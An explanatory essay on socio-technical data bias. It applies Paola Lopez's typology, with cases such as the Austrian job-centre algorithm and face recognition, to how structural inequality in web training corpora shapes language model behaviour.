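# Socio-technical data bias: how structural inequality in training data becomes bias in language model behaviour

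## What socio-technical data bias is

Socio-technical data bias is a systematic difference, caused by structural inequality, between data and the phenomenon the data should depict. Structural inequality is a lasting disadvantage that institutions and social practice produce for some group. Paola Lopez defined the concept in *Bias does not equal bias* (2021), with examples from face recognition, health care and an Austrian job-centre algorithm. Fatma Elsafoury and David Hartmann applied it to language models in *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025). They argue, roughly, that most hate speech targets marginalized groups, and that some models learn from social-media text containing it and come to associate those groups with hate.

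That is a causal claim with several steps, from how people treat one another to the text a program produces. Judging it requires some idea of how the program produces text.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. Developers first collect a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that usually includes much of the public web. They then run the model over this text, and it predicts each word from the words before it by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. An optimization procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that the same word would get a somewhat higher probability next time. Models actually predict tokens, which can be parts of words, but the difference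 doesn't matter here.

The adjustment depends on a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word. Over a corpus of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, training lowers the average penalty

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

If a passage in the corpus begins "she works as a" and continues with "nurse", a model that gave "nurse" a probability of 0.05 receives a penalty of about 3.0, while a probability of 0.20 would reduce the penalty to about 1.6. Across all the passages that begin this way, the model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in which the continuations occur in the text. The number of women who actually work as nurses affects the penalty only to the extent that writers reported it.

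This stage produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus. An older design, the masked language model, learns to fill in hidden words within a sentence. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known example, and much research on bias uses such models.

Most people never use a base model directly. Before release, developers usually train it further on sample instructions and answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that meet some standard. This post-training shapes how the model answers, but it starts from parameters learned from the corpus, so both stages can affect what a model writes about a group of people.

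### Two questions about data

Lopez classifies data bias by asking whether the data differ systematically from what they should depict and, if so, whether structural inequality causes the difference. Systematic errors matter because they skew the data in a consistent direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many records.

| Type | Do the data diverge from what they should depict? | Does structural inequality cause the divergence? | Example |
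| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical data bias | Yes | No | A room thermometer beside a heater |
| Socio-technical data bias | Yes | Yes | Face datasets with few dark-skinned women |
| Societal data bias | No | There is no divergence; the inequality is in the world the data depict | Employment records showing that women find jobs less often |

Answering the second question requires a test for structural inequality, and Lopez takes hers from law. She counts an inequality as structural if it divides people by a feature, such as gender, age or disability, that anti-discrimination law protects in the country and setting where people use the system. Under her definition, an employment algorithm that treats people differently by gender, with potentially harmful effects, raises a problem, but one that treats them differently by education does not, because Austrian law does not protect education.

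This rule is useful because the analyst does not first have to choose among the many competing definitions of fairness. But, as Lopez acknowledges, poverty is not a protected feature in the European Union directives or the American statutes she considers, so the rule does not cover economic disadvantage as such. She also notes that the law tends to handle features one at a time, which makes it hard to address disadvantage that comes from a combination of them.

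### A thermometer beside a heater

Lopez's simplest example of technical data bias is a thermometer that should measure the temperature of a room but hangs next to a heating unit. Its readings are always too high because of bad placement, not social inequality. The case interests her if the wrong readings can systematically harm disadvantaged people, for instance because the thermometer controls the heating. This condition distinguishes technical data bias from the ordinary statistical idea of invalid data, which is defined without reference to who is harmed.

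Her realistic example is the use of old labour-market records during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Austrian job-centre algorithm estimated people's chances of finding work from records that began in 2015. The pandemic then disrupted tourism, retail, temporary work, production and construction, and the records no longer described the market that jobseekers faced. These industries rely heavily on precarious workers, so an error that did not originate in inequality could still mostly harm people who were already badly off. The typology classifies divergences by their cause, not by how much harm they do.

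### Faces and health costs

Lopez illustrates socio-technical data bias with a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender and found that it was less accurate for darker-skinned people and least accurate for darker-skinned women. They also found that two standard benchmark datasets, which developers used to check accuracy, contained disproportionately few darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on these women and still score well.

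Lopez concludes that the programs had learned what a face is mainly from white faces, especially white men's, when the data should have covered the range of human faces. She places this in a longer history in which makers of photographic film standardized chemical processes that favoured light skin and left dark faces undifferentiated. Her explanation is plausible, but part of it is inferred. On her account, Buolamwini and Gebru documented imbalanced benchmarks and the products' unequal performance, which are only indirect evidence of what the training data contained. Lopez accepts this kind of inference, and counts it as a strength of her typology that people can apply it from a system's results without access to its inner workings. That may be the only option for a critic of a closed commercial system, but it means that a classification can rest on a guess about data nobody outside the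 company has examined.

Such failures still occur. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because a biometric identity check did not recognize him. They attribute the higher error rates of such software to the under-representation of marginalized groups in datasets, and criticize a draft reform of Germany's equal-treatment act for omitting algorithmic discrimination. Lopez's definition takes only the list of protected features from the law, so it would cover the driver's case whether or not the statute mentions algorithms.

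In her other main example, no one is missing from the data. Hospitals and insurers in the United States used a program to find patients who needed extra care. The program should have predicted medical need, but need is hard to quantify, so its developers used the cost of care as a proxy, a stand-in variable that is easier to measure. A 2019 study led by Ziad Obermeyer found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same need. Suppose, with invented figures, that a white patient's care costs $10,000 a year and an equally ill Black patient's care costs $7,000. A program that predicts costs will rank the white patient as more urgent. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

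The cost records may have been accurate. As a record of spending, they would show societal data bias, because they would correctly depict a system that spends less on Black patients. They diverge from reality only when used as a measure of need. The same data can therefore fall under either type of bias, depending on what the analyst thinks it should depict. Most people will quickly agree on what data about faces or medical need should depict, but this is much less obvious for text.

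### Less visible, overly visible, wrongly depicted

Lopez describes three forms of socio-technical data bias. In one, a group is less visible in the data than in reality. For example, the face datasets underrepresent dark-skinned women, and the cost figures understate Black patients' medical need.

A group can also be overly visible. Her example is the United States, where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, for reasons related to race, and so record more offences there. A program that predicts crime from those records then directs more patrols to the same streets. Adding more data of the same kind would not help, because the excess attention produced the error.

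The remaining form is wrong depiction, where the data include a group but describe it falsely. The closest example is the Austrian job-centre algorithm, whose gender entry allowed only "male" and "female", although Austrian law recognizes further options. According to Lopez, these options were missing because nobody considered them important enough to change the database. She concedes that one could also classify the entry as societal data bias, since it reflects a society that mostly sorts people into two genders.

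Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives nearly the same list. It uses "representation bias" to cover under-representation, misrepresentation and "hyperrepresentation" of groups in training data. Unlike Birhane, Lopez includes structural inequality in her definition, so her term covers why the data are wrong as well as how.

### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

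People most often confuse socio-technical data bias with societal data bias, and Lopez built her typology largely to distinguish the two. Her case study is a system that the Austrian public employment service (AMS) announced in 2018. The system estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding work and sorted people into groups that would receive different support.

Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the method from published documents. The system used logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each entry in a person's file and converts the sum into a probability. People with at least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within seven months went into group A. People with at most a 25% chance of 180 days' work within two years went into group C. Everyone else went into group B, where the AMS meant to concentrate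 its money because it reasoned that expensive programmes did little for the other two groups.

The illustrative model published by the AMS's contractor gave "female" a coefficient of −0.14 and also lowered the score for care duties, but only for women. The coefficient multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87, so if a man's estimated chance is 50%, a woman with an otherwise identical file gets about 46.5%. The difference is modest, but the groups have sharp cutoffs, and Allhutter and colleagues point out that a single percentage point could decide whether someone received full support.

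Women in Austria did find jobs less often than men with the same entries, and Lopez regards the deduction as a correct, if simplified, depiction of this. The AMS defended itself similarly, citing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. But Lopez disagrees with the AMS about how to use the estimates. She argues that they could have served as a diagnosis, with help going first to the people with the lowest chances. Under the actual plan, even with corrected data, someone with one disadvantage might end up in the well-supported group B, while a woman over 50 with care duties and a non-EU passport might fall into group C because her disadvantages added up.

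The early criticism may have overstated how much group C stood to lose. According to a later trade-press report, PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in group C would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost mainly the expensive specialist training.

A more basic doubt about the example is whether the data depicted the labour market correctly. Allhutter and colleagues give several reasons to think they did so only in part. The model treated women as one group, although some industries prefer to hire them. It reduced all occupations to "production" or "service". The AMS could lawfully have used data on how employers recruit but left them out, so the model attributed the whole problem to the jobseekers. People with a "migration background" often had incomplete records, which may have led to more mistakes about them. If enough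 of this is right, some of what Lopez calls societal data bias is socio-technical. The −0.14 coefficient could combine real discrimination by employers with distortions in how the AMS recorded and grouped people, and the number alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

The system never went into mandatory nationwide use. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, effective January 2021, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. Lopez's article appeared while an appeal was pending. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set aside the lower court's judgment. It relied on a new European ruling on credit scores, under which a computed probability can count as an automated decision if it largely determines what a human official does. The lower court had not established how far the scores would guide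 the advisers, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records the court's finding that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score. Eurofound adds that the decision supports continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its work on the system in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival. The litigation concerned data protection, specifically whether the processing had a legal basis and whether a machine was in effect making the decision. It did not settle whether a job centre may give women lower scores because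 employers treat them less favourably.

### Where the borders blur

Lopez says that her types blend into one another, as they do in criminal risk assessment. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, was not equally accurate for people of different races. Lopez classifies this unequal accuracy as socio-technical. Another tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, asks about unemployment, money problems, school suspensions and arrests before the age of 16. Lopez argues that even if its predictions were accurate, they would show how closely racialized poverty and the official definition of crime overlap, which makes it a case of societal data bias. How a tool is classified can thus depend on which of its properties the analyst looks at.

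Better measurement alone cannot show that data diverge from reality, because someone must first decide which version of reality to compare them with. Lopez calls that decision a normative act. She makes a related point in the Weizenbaum Institute's 2023 interview *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias*. Anyone who tests a system for bias has to define bias for that case and choose or build the test data. These decisions carry values, so in her words there is no "objective" bias test. This need not make the typology arbitrary. Two people who agree that a health program should track need will also agree about the cost proxy. But they have to agree on the target first, and a classification is hard to check if its target is unstated.

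### An older typology

Lopez was revising a scheme that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. They called a computer system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, and they sorted biases by source. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, as when educational software appeals more to boys than to girls. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, as when a database of organ donors favours the people who appear on the first screen. Emergent bias arises in use, as when a medical system for AIDS patients cannot incorporate new discoveries.

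The two schemes use the word "technical" differently. For Friedman and Nissenbaum it refers to the machinery, while Lopez applies it to any mismeasurement or misconception that structural inequality did not cause. A more useful difference concerns what Friedman and Nissenbaum call pre-existing bias. The 1996 scheme puts the health-cost program and the Austrian deduction for women together because both have their roots in social institutions. Lopez separates them because the cost figures misstate what they should measure and the Austrian records, on her reading, do not. She holds that improving the data or the target can in theory repair the first kind of system, while the second calls for a change in how people use it. Because her scheme focuses on data, it has no separate type for emergent bias, which she handles through her general insistence that every system must be judged in its context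 of use.

### From biased data to biased behaviour

All of Lopez's types describe data, while Elsafoury and Hartmann study what models do. They link data to model behaviour in two sentences. The first defines socio-technical data bias and is presented as a quotation from Lopez, though it condenses her wording. Its opening, about a "systematic divergence between the data and the phenomenon", follows her section on the concept, and its ending, "due to structural inequalities", matches a phrase in her abstract. The summary is fair, but it leaves out Lopez's explanation that inequality gets into data through the over-, under- or misrepresentation of disadvantaged groups, which results from a structurally biased way of producing the data.

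Elsafoury and Hartmann also drop the tie to anti-discrimination law, and identify marginalized groups by their small numbers, their lack of power, or both. They note that Germany's roughly 50,000 Danes are a minority by number but are not marginalized, while its 2.5 million refugees are. Black South Africans under apartheid were the majority and had no power. A test that relied on national law for its list of protected features would have failed there, because apartheid was itself a legal order. A definition independent of national law is probably also the only workable one for a study that covers 25 countries. However, it means that "structural inequality" no longer has the fixed meaning that Lopez gave it.

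In their second sentence, Elsafoury and Hartmann write that the divergence in the data is then reflected in what language models do, and they call this behaviour "socio-technical bias". Lopez had used that shorter phrase for the data. Elsafoury and Hartmann give the cause and its supposed effect almost the same name. They add that the bias could also be described as "social bias", which they define as prejudicial or unfair discrimination for or against a person, a group or a set of ideas. Because this definition doesn't mention divergence in the data, it would equally cover the effects of societal data bias, a type that Lopez insists on keeping strictly separate.

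They go on to measure offensive stereotyping bias, a systematic association in a model between a marginalized group and pejorative or toxic language, in 23 models and for 270 marginalized groups. They explain only briefly why they call it socio-technical. They cite a United Nations page for the figure that more than 70% of people targeted by hate speech belong to marginalized groups, and they treat hate speech as a result of structural inequality. They also point to earlier work on language models that learned from hateful social-media content, though they say only that "some" models did so.

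Naming a behaviour after its presumed cause is a problem because different causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a base model gives "nurse" a high probability after "she works as a". If women hold most nursing jobs and the corpus reflects that proportion accurately, the model has learned from correct data about an unequal labour market. If the corpus exaggerates the proportion because writers stereotype women, the model has learned from socio-technical data bias. The probability could be the same in both cases, and post-training might also have raised or lowered it.

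Lopez's interview describes a real case of this kind. In 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's automatic image previews tended to crop out Black people, and the company's own researchers tested the tool and found it biased. Its developers had trained it on recordings of where test participants looked in a picture, so the participants' viewing habits are an obvious possible cause. Lopez thinks bias can enter a system this way, but she warns that such tools are opaque and that it is not clear this one did what its makers intended. The tests showed that the tool was biased but not why. To trace a language model's behaviour to socio-technical data bias, a researcher would have to examine the corpus as well as the model, and would first have to say what the corpus should have looked like.

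## What a text corpus is supposed to depict

Lopez's definition requires a phenomenon to check the data against. Hospital data, for example, should track how ill patients are. A pretraining corpus has no obvious phenomenon of this kind, because developers don't collect it to measure anything. They want a very large amount of text for a model to learn from, and they mostly take what they can easily get. Anyone who applies the definition to a language model therefore has to specify what the training corpus should depict.

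Calling a corpus biased in the statistical sense requires saying what it should depict, because statistical bias is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, tentatively trace this meaning to the statistician Ronald Fisher. They also reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition beyond a mathematical or technical one. Elsafoury and Hartmann improve on this by adopting Lopez's definition, but they do not say what an unbiased corpus would look like.

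Datasets built for one task are easier to judge than general corpora because they have a specific target. A collection of posts for training a hate-speech detector might aim to cover what American teenagers write on social media. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that every such dataset falls short of its target. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that developers of general corpora describe their target only vaguely, in phrases like "a broad swath of internet data".

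### Three standards for the same posts

A corpus could be meant to depict the groups that people write about, the attitudes of a population, or the language that people actually write. Whether it is accurate depends on which of these is chosen. Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 posts about a small religious minority and that 300 of them are hateful, the same proportion as on the platform they came from. Suppose also that surveys show 5% of the population is hostile to the minority.

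If the posts are supposed to depict the minority, the hateful ones depict it wrongly. They call its members criminals or parasites, which is false however often it is repeated. Lopez would call this wrong depiction, and the data bias is socio-technical if the hatred stems from the group's lasting disadvantage. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, mentions that the word "football" may occur often in abusive tweets, which should not lead a model to treat all sports fans as violent. Those tweets also depict fans wrongly, but structural inequality did not cause the error, so the bias counts as technical.

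Even if every sentence in a corpus is true, the corpus can misrepresent a group by linking it to some topics too often. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites research which found that texts about mental illness overrepresent gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction.

A lot of text makes no claim about anyone, so this standard is hard to apply to it. A threat is neither true nor false, and a novel doesn't have to be accurate. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it contains the same word as the post it condemns. One can say loosely that a slur misrepresents a person, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the divergence.

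If the corpus should instead depict public attitudes, as an opinion poll does, the one in the example exaggerates hostility sixfold. Real corpora may well exaggerate it too, given the evidence that a small share of users write most hateful posts. Bender and colleagues argue that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English web text than in the American and British populations. Their evidence mostly concerns who takes part in online discussion and whose writing remains after moderation and filtering. It makes such overrepresentation plausible, but they do not measure how common the views are in the text or in the populations.

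Again, whether such an exaggeration is socio-technical depends on its cause. If harassment drives members of the minority off the platform, so that hostile posts make up a larger share of what remains, inequality produced the skew. If angry people post more about everything, the case is closer to the thermometer example.

Someone also has to choose which population a corpus should depict. Elsafoury and Hartmann found high bias scores against Egyptians in Arabic models. They speculate that some of these models were trained on text written in the Gulf states, where Egyptian migrants have suffered racist attacks. Such text could reflect attitudes in the Gulf fairly well while badly misrepresenting those in Egypt.

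The remaining standard is the language people actually write, and the invented corpus meets it. Thirty per cent of posts about the minority are hateful both on the platform and in the corpus, so the hatred is societal data bias, an accurate record of an unequal society. Grieve and colleagues state this standard most precisely. They define a variety of language as a population of texts, delimited mainly by who produced them, in what setting and in what period, and a corpus as a sample from such a population. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg took a similar position in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), his reply to Bender and colleagues. Rogers reports his argument that, for some valid purposes, a model of language use should follow real usage rather than anyone's view of what usage ought to be.

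Even then, data can diverge from their target, depending on which texts the corpus is meant to depict. An anonymous reviewer told Rogers that training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe" rather than samples. Rogers replied that web text is only part of what people say and write. People have unequal access to technology and unequal means of defending their privacy and copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep huge volumes of their users' writing out of reach. A large crawl may therefore depict human language poorly even if it depicts the public web fairly well.

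### What the socio-technical label rests on

Elsafoury and Hartmann rely on one of these standards, without naming it, when they classify the effects of hateful social-media text as socio-technical. They argue that hate speech results from structural inequality, since most of its targets belong to marginalized groups. But societal data bias also results from structural inequality. The two types differ only in whether the corpus diverges from what it is supposed to depict, and a statistic about the targets of hate speech does not establish that it does.

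Elsafoury and Hartmann explain their German and Arabic results differently. In most of the German models they tested, scores were worse for Syrian, Afghan and other refugees than for Germans, while scores for Ukrainians were sometimes better than for Germans. They say this reflects how Germans and other Europeans feel about non-white refugees. If so, the models picked up public attitudes fairly accurately. For Arabic models, they suggest that demeaning stereotypes of Arabs in Western news reports passed into Arabic translations, and from there into the models. That would be misdepiction of a group, and a good example of socio-technical data bias. Both explanations are conjectures, because Elsafoury and Hartmann did not systematically analyse the training text.

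Elsafoury's earlier work has the same ambiguity. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) supports a bias measure by showing that its scores correlate strongly with the percentages of people in marginalized groups who experience online hate. This correlation is evidence for the measure only if a model should reflect the hate that those groups actually receive. But *Thesis Distillation* (2023), Elsafoury's summary of a doctoral thesis, attributes bias partly to "imbalanced representation", which implies that the data should have been balanced differently.

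The socio-technical label is easiest to defend if the corpus is judged against the groups it describes. By that standard, a model that links refugees with abuse has learned something false, or at least unfair, about refugees, however accurately it has learned how people talk about them. Lopez allows this choice, since she accepts that her types have blurry boundaries and that classifying a bias is partly normative. But another analyst could judge the corpus against what people actually write and call the bias in the same posts societal without making a factual mistake, and no experiment on the model would settle the disagreement.

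### What better data can repair

The distinction between these types of bias matters because Lopez attaches different remedies to them. She holds that improving the data, the target variable or the model can in theory repair technical and socio-technical data bias. Her best example is the health-cost program. After it was repaired, significantly more Black patients received additional care.

She thinks repair is the wrong aim for societal data bias. Without the gender entry and similar variables, the Austrian job-centre model would predict less accurately, and women would still face the same employers. In her view, the job centre has to change how it uses the scores, and she leaves open whether the system should be banned.

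For the invented corpus, each standard leads to a different repair. Developers who want to depict the minority correctly would remove all 300 hateful posts, or outweigh them with better descriptions. To match public attitudes, they would keep the 700 other posts and some number $h$ of hateful ones, such that

$$\frac{h}{h+700} = 0.05,$$

which gives about 37. (This treats each post as one person's opinion, which is crude.) If they want to depict what people post, they would keep all 300 and, following Lopez, look for the remedy in how people use the model.

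That last remedy is much easier to apply to a job centre than to a general-purpose language model. The Austrian system had one purpose, and its critics could trace what a low score would mean for a jobseeker. A single base model can end up in a chat assistant, a tool that summarizes job applications, or a program that helps moderators find hate speech, which probably works better if the model was trained on plenty of it. Rogers similarly notes that people who study social biases should not delete racist comments from their corpus, while developers may well want a system that is less racist than its input. One corpus can't fully serve both groups, and the developer does not know most of a model's uses in advance.

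Lopez insists that no system is harmful or beneficial in itself, so she would presumably assess each use separately. This is consistent but gives little guidance to a developer who has to choose the training text before the uses exist. It also divides the work of fixing the problem between the developer, who controls the corpus and the post-training, and the company or public agency that builds on the model and controls much of its use.

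Lopez's later work, *More than the Sum of its Parts* (2024), does not remove the difficulty. In it she turns from types of bias to what she calls "susceptibility to algorithmic disadvantage". She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality as a matter of how people stand in relation to one another, and looks at encounters between individuals and the state. This framework would fit an agency that used a language model to decide benefit claims, but not a base model that nobody has yet put to use.

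Another remedy doesn't fit neatly under either better data or a different use. According to Rogers, Goldberg and others suggested that developers could keep hateful text and use it to build a representation of what the model should avoid, then filter such output as the model generates text. The corpus could then remain an accurate record of hateful language while the product rarely produced any. Lopez includes changes to the model among her repairs for data that diverge from reality, but here the data may be accurate. Rogers regards the choice between filtering output and curating data as an empirical question, and adds that filtering still requires data work, because someone has to identify hateful text and build a test set to find out whether the filter works.

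### Accurate samples and deliberate choices

Grieve and colleagues make the most systematic case for reducing bias by making the corpus more accurate. They argue that developers should first decide which variety of language a model is for, and then sample its dialects and situations in the right proportions. A corpus of American English drawn mainly from highly educated, middle-class white people in coastal cities would fail this test. They expect a model trained on a better sample to process the language of more social groups correctly. They also expect it to repeat fewer stereotypes, because more of the text about groups now described by others would come from members of those groups.

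The first expectation follows quite directly from how training works, since a model is bad at predicting what is rare in its training data. The second is less certain. Suppose the 1,000 posts left out the minority's own writing, and an accurate sample would add 500 posts by its members, none of them hateful. The hateful share would improve from 30% to 20%, but the 300 hateful posts would remain. A very small group might add far fewer posts. Grieve and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two hypothetical models, so the size of the effect remains open.

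They also concede that a model trained on a socially balanced corpus of English could still write racist text, because some English text is racist. The model might only spread its stereotypes more evenly. They propose giving extra weight to the language of groups that society has disadvantaged, or whose outlook it wants to encourage. This may be sensible, but the corpus would then represent the language somebody would like a model to learn from rather than the language people write, so accuracy can't determine the weights.

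Bender and colleagues are more open about this choice. They want developers to decide what to put into a corpus, and to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, instead of collecting everything and then trying to remove the worst. They follow the example of the movement to decolonize education, which has turned to oral histories because written texts overrepresent colonial views. They object that hateful views are overrepresented relative to the population, but they would not be satisfied with a corpus that matched the population exactly.

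One reason Bender and colleagues give is that social movements change how people talk about a group, and a model trained on older text can keep the earlier, less inclusive language in circulation, which they call "value-lock". An accurate corpus of the past thirty years would contain a lot of language that its writers have since abandoned. Grieve and colleagues include the period in their definition of a variety and recommend regular updates, which can solve part of this problem. But updates only follow changes in usage that have already happened, while Bender and colleagues also want to include views that are still marginal.

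Rogers accepts that somebody's values will decide what goes into a deliberately curated corpus, but replies that using whatever text is convenient is also curation. She proposes that developers document whom and what a corpus represents, so that users can judge whether it suits their purpose. Some corpora would be convenience samples, and others would be built to depict a world without racial prejudice. This documentation would make Lopez's typology much more useful, because critics need a stated target before they can say that a corpus diverges from it. Bender and colleagues go further and propose that developers collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document, a rule that would probably have excluded the corpora behind most large models.

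### The legal test, applied to text

Lopez counts an inequality as structural only if anti-discrimination law protects the feature in question, which has odd results for text. The laws she considers do not protect people from discrimination for being poor, so a corpus full of posts that call welfare claimants lazy would have technical data bias, the same type of bias as readings from a thermometer beside a heater. A researcher who looks only for socio-technical data bias would therefore miss the posts. The label might not matter to a developer who looks for every error, since Lopez thinks developers can in theory repair both types.

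Bias can also depend on a combination of protected features, and an analyst who checks gender and then race separately could miss it. For example, Elsafoury and Hartmann found that models often sexualized Black women in their completions, and did so less often with Arab or European women. Lopez, following the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, says that the law focuses on what caused the damage when it should focus on who is suffering.

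The rule also refers to the law of the country where people use the system. A job-centre algorithm is used in one country, but a language model may have users in a hundred, so the same posts could fall under different types in different countries. A feature can also mean different things in different places. Rogers points out that discrimination by skin tone exists in both the United States and India, but that skin tone stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. Bender and colleagues observe that bias tests generally start from the attributes that American law protects, so they may miss groups that nobody thought to include.

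Even within one country, the law may be a poor guide to structural inequality. Lopez assumes that legislators protect certain features because they recognize structural inequalities and want to counter them. Kim and Eisler (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, discuss the American doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. They describe the doctrine's wider status as contested. On the prevalent view, they write, courts use it to uncover discriminatory intent that could not otherwise be proved. Kim and Eisler leave open whether it also corrects structural inequality. Lopez's typology uses only the list of protected features, so it does not depend on this doctrine. But if lawyers disagree about whether the law is aimed at structural inequality, its list of features is weaker evidence of where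 such inequality exists.

Elsafoury and Hartmann avoid most of this by defining marginalized groups through numbers and power. Their definition could include people in poverty, although the six attributes they test do not cover poverty. But a researcher who uses this definition has to argue that each group qualifies.

### What the word "bias" can hide

Some critics would drop the word "bias" altogether. In an essay for the research organization Data & Society, Kinjal Dave traces the term through social psychology to Walter Lippmann's 1922 account of stereotypes, which he described as distorted pictures in a person's mind. Dave argues that calling an algorithm biased treats it as a flawed individual, which draws attention to engineers' intentions and away from the power of the institutions they work for. Dave prefers terms such as "institutional racism", which Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton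 coined in 1967 for the way accepted institutions produce racially unequal outcomes.

The objection is weaker against Lopez than against most researchers, because her definition includes structural inequality. It applies better to a table of bias scores for 23 models, which readers can easily mistake for a ranking of individuals by prejudice. However, "institutional racism" covers both the health-cost program and the accurate record of a racist labour market, so using the term doesn't show whether better data would help. Ghosh and Wilson suggest a more modest correction, keeping bias separate from harm. In their view, every dataset leans towards some outlook, and researchers need to show that the lean harms someone.

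### The price of being represented

When a group is missing from the data or appears there mainly as a target, Lopez is wary of the natural fix, collecting more data from its members. Her example is Google's Pixel 4, a phone that owners could unlock with their faces. A promotional video showed a Black woman unlocking the phone in a dark room, an implicit answer to the criticism that facial recognition software failed on dark skin.

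Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, describes how a contractor gathered some of the training data. Its workers offered Black people gift cards to fill in a survey and play a "selfie game", and did not make clear that the phone was recording their faces. They approached students and homeless people, among others, and many later said they had not known what they were signing. Some workers told the *New York Daily News* that Google managers had instructed them to target homeless people because they were the least likely to understand the terms or talk to the press. Google said it wanted the feature to be as fair as possible. It suspended the project and began investigating the contractor.

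Bad representation also harms people. Lopez cites cases in which police wrongly arrested Black men after a face-recognition program misidentified them. She invokes the legal scholar Martha Minow's "dilemma of difference", in which both noticing a difference and ignoring it can deepen the inequality. She argues that whether people want a system to recognize them depends on what the system is for, and that members of the same group will disagree.

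Text raises the same problem less visibly, because developers can copy public writing without meeting the writer. According to Bender and colleagues, some older people prefer to discuss sensitive topics, including age discrimination, on blogs rather than popular social media. Their posts would improve a corpus's picture of old age, but the writers may not agree to this use. Including the posts can also expose the people who wrote them. Rogers cites an experiment in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorized personal contact details that appeared on only a few web pages.

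## Whose writing reaches the corpus

Before a sentence can become training data, its writer has to be online and publish it where a crawler can copy it. The sentence then has to pass several filters. Groups drop out at each step, though not always the same groups, and researchers have measured some of these losses much better than others.

### Who can publish

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, while 2 billion remain offline. According to 王's (2026) Xinhua report on the same figures, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income countries. The gaps between city and countryside (82% and 63%) and between men and women (79% and 74%) are smaller.

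Many internet users publish little or nothing online, so these figures probably understate how unequal public writing is. According to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), most users have basic digital skills, but more advanced skills, such as creating content, are developing more slowly.

### What a crawl contains

Developers of open corpora mostly start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and shares the copies for free. English dominates the web, with 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Shares of crawled pages can differ from these shares of websites. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists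 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages in a 2026 crawl. The estimate of 1.7 billion speakers is rough, and more likely too low than too high, because it uses speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages.

The language shares depend on a program called CLD2. Common Crawl's statistics label each page with the language that CLD2 ranks first, so a page in a language it doesn't recognize gets the wrong label or none. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a test of such programs for 109 languages, and Skrenta (2026), in *Common Crawl Foundation*, describes overlooked languages as a growing part of the organization's work.

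Writing in English doesn't guarantee inclusion either. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, which Google researchers made from the English pages in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian blog may well be hosted on an American server, so the true gap is smaller, but this is unlikely to explain all of the ratio of more than 3,000 to one between the United States and Nigeria.

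Most of the English in these corpora is also of one kind. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans use. A classifier that other researchers had built from geolocated tweets and census data assigned under 0.5% of documents in each corpus to this variety. Dodge and colleagues had earlier applied the same classifier to C4, where it labelled 97.8% of documents as white-aligned English, 0.07% as African American English and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English.

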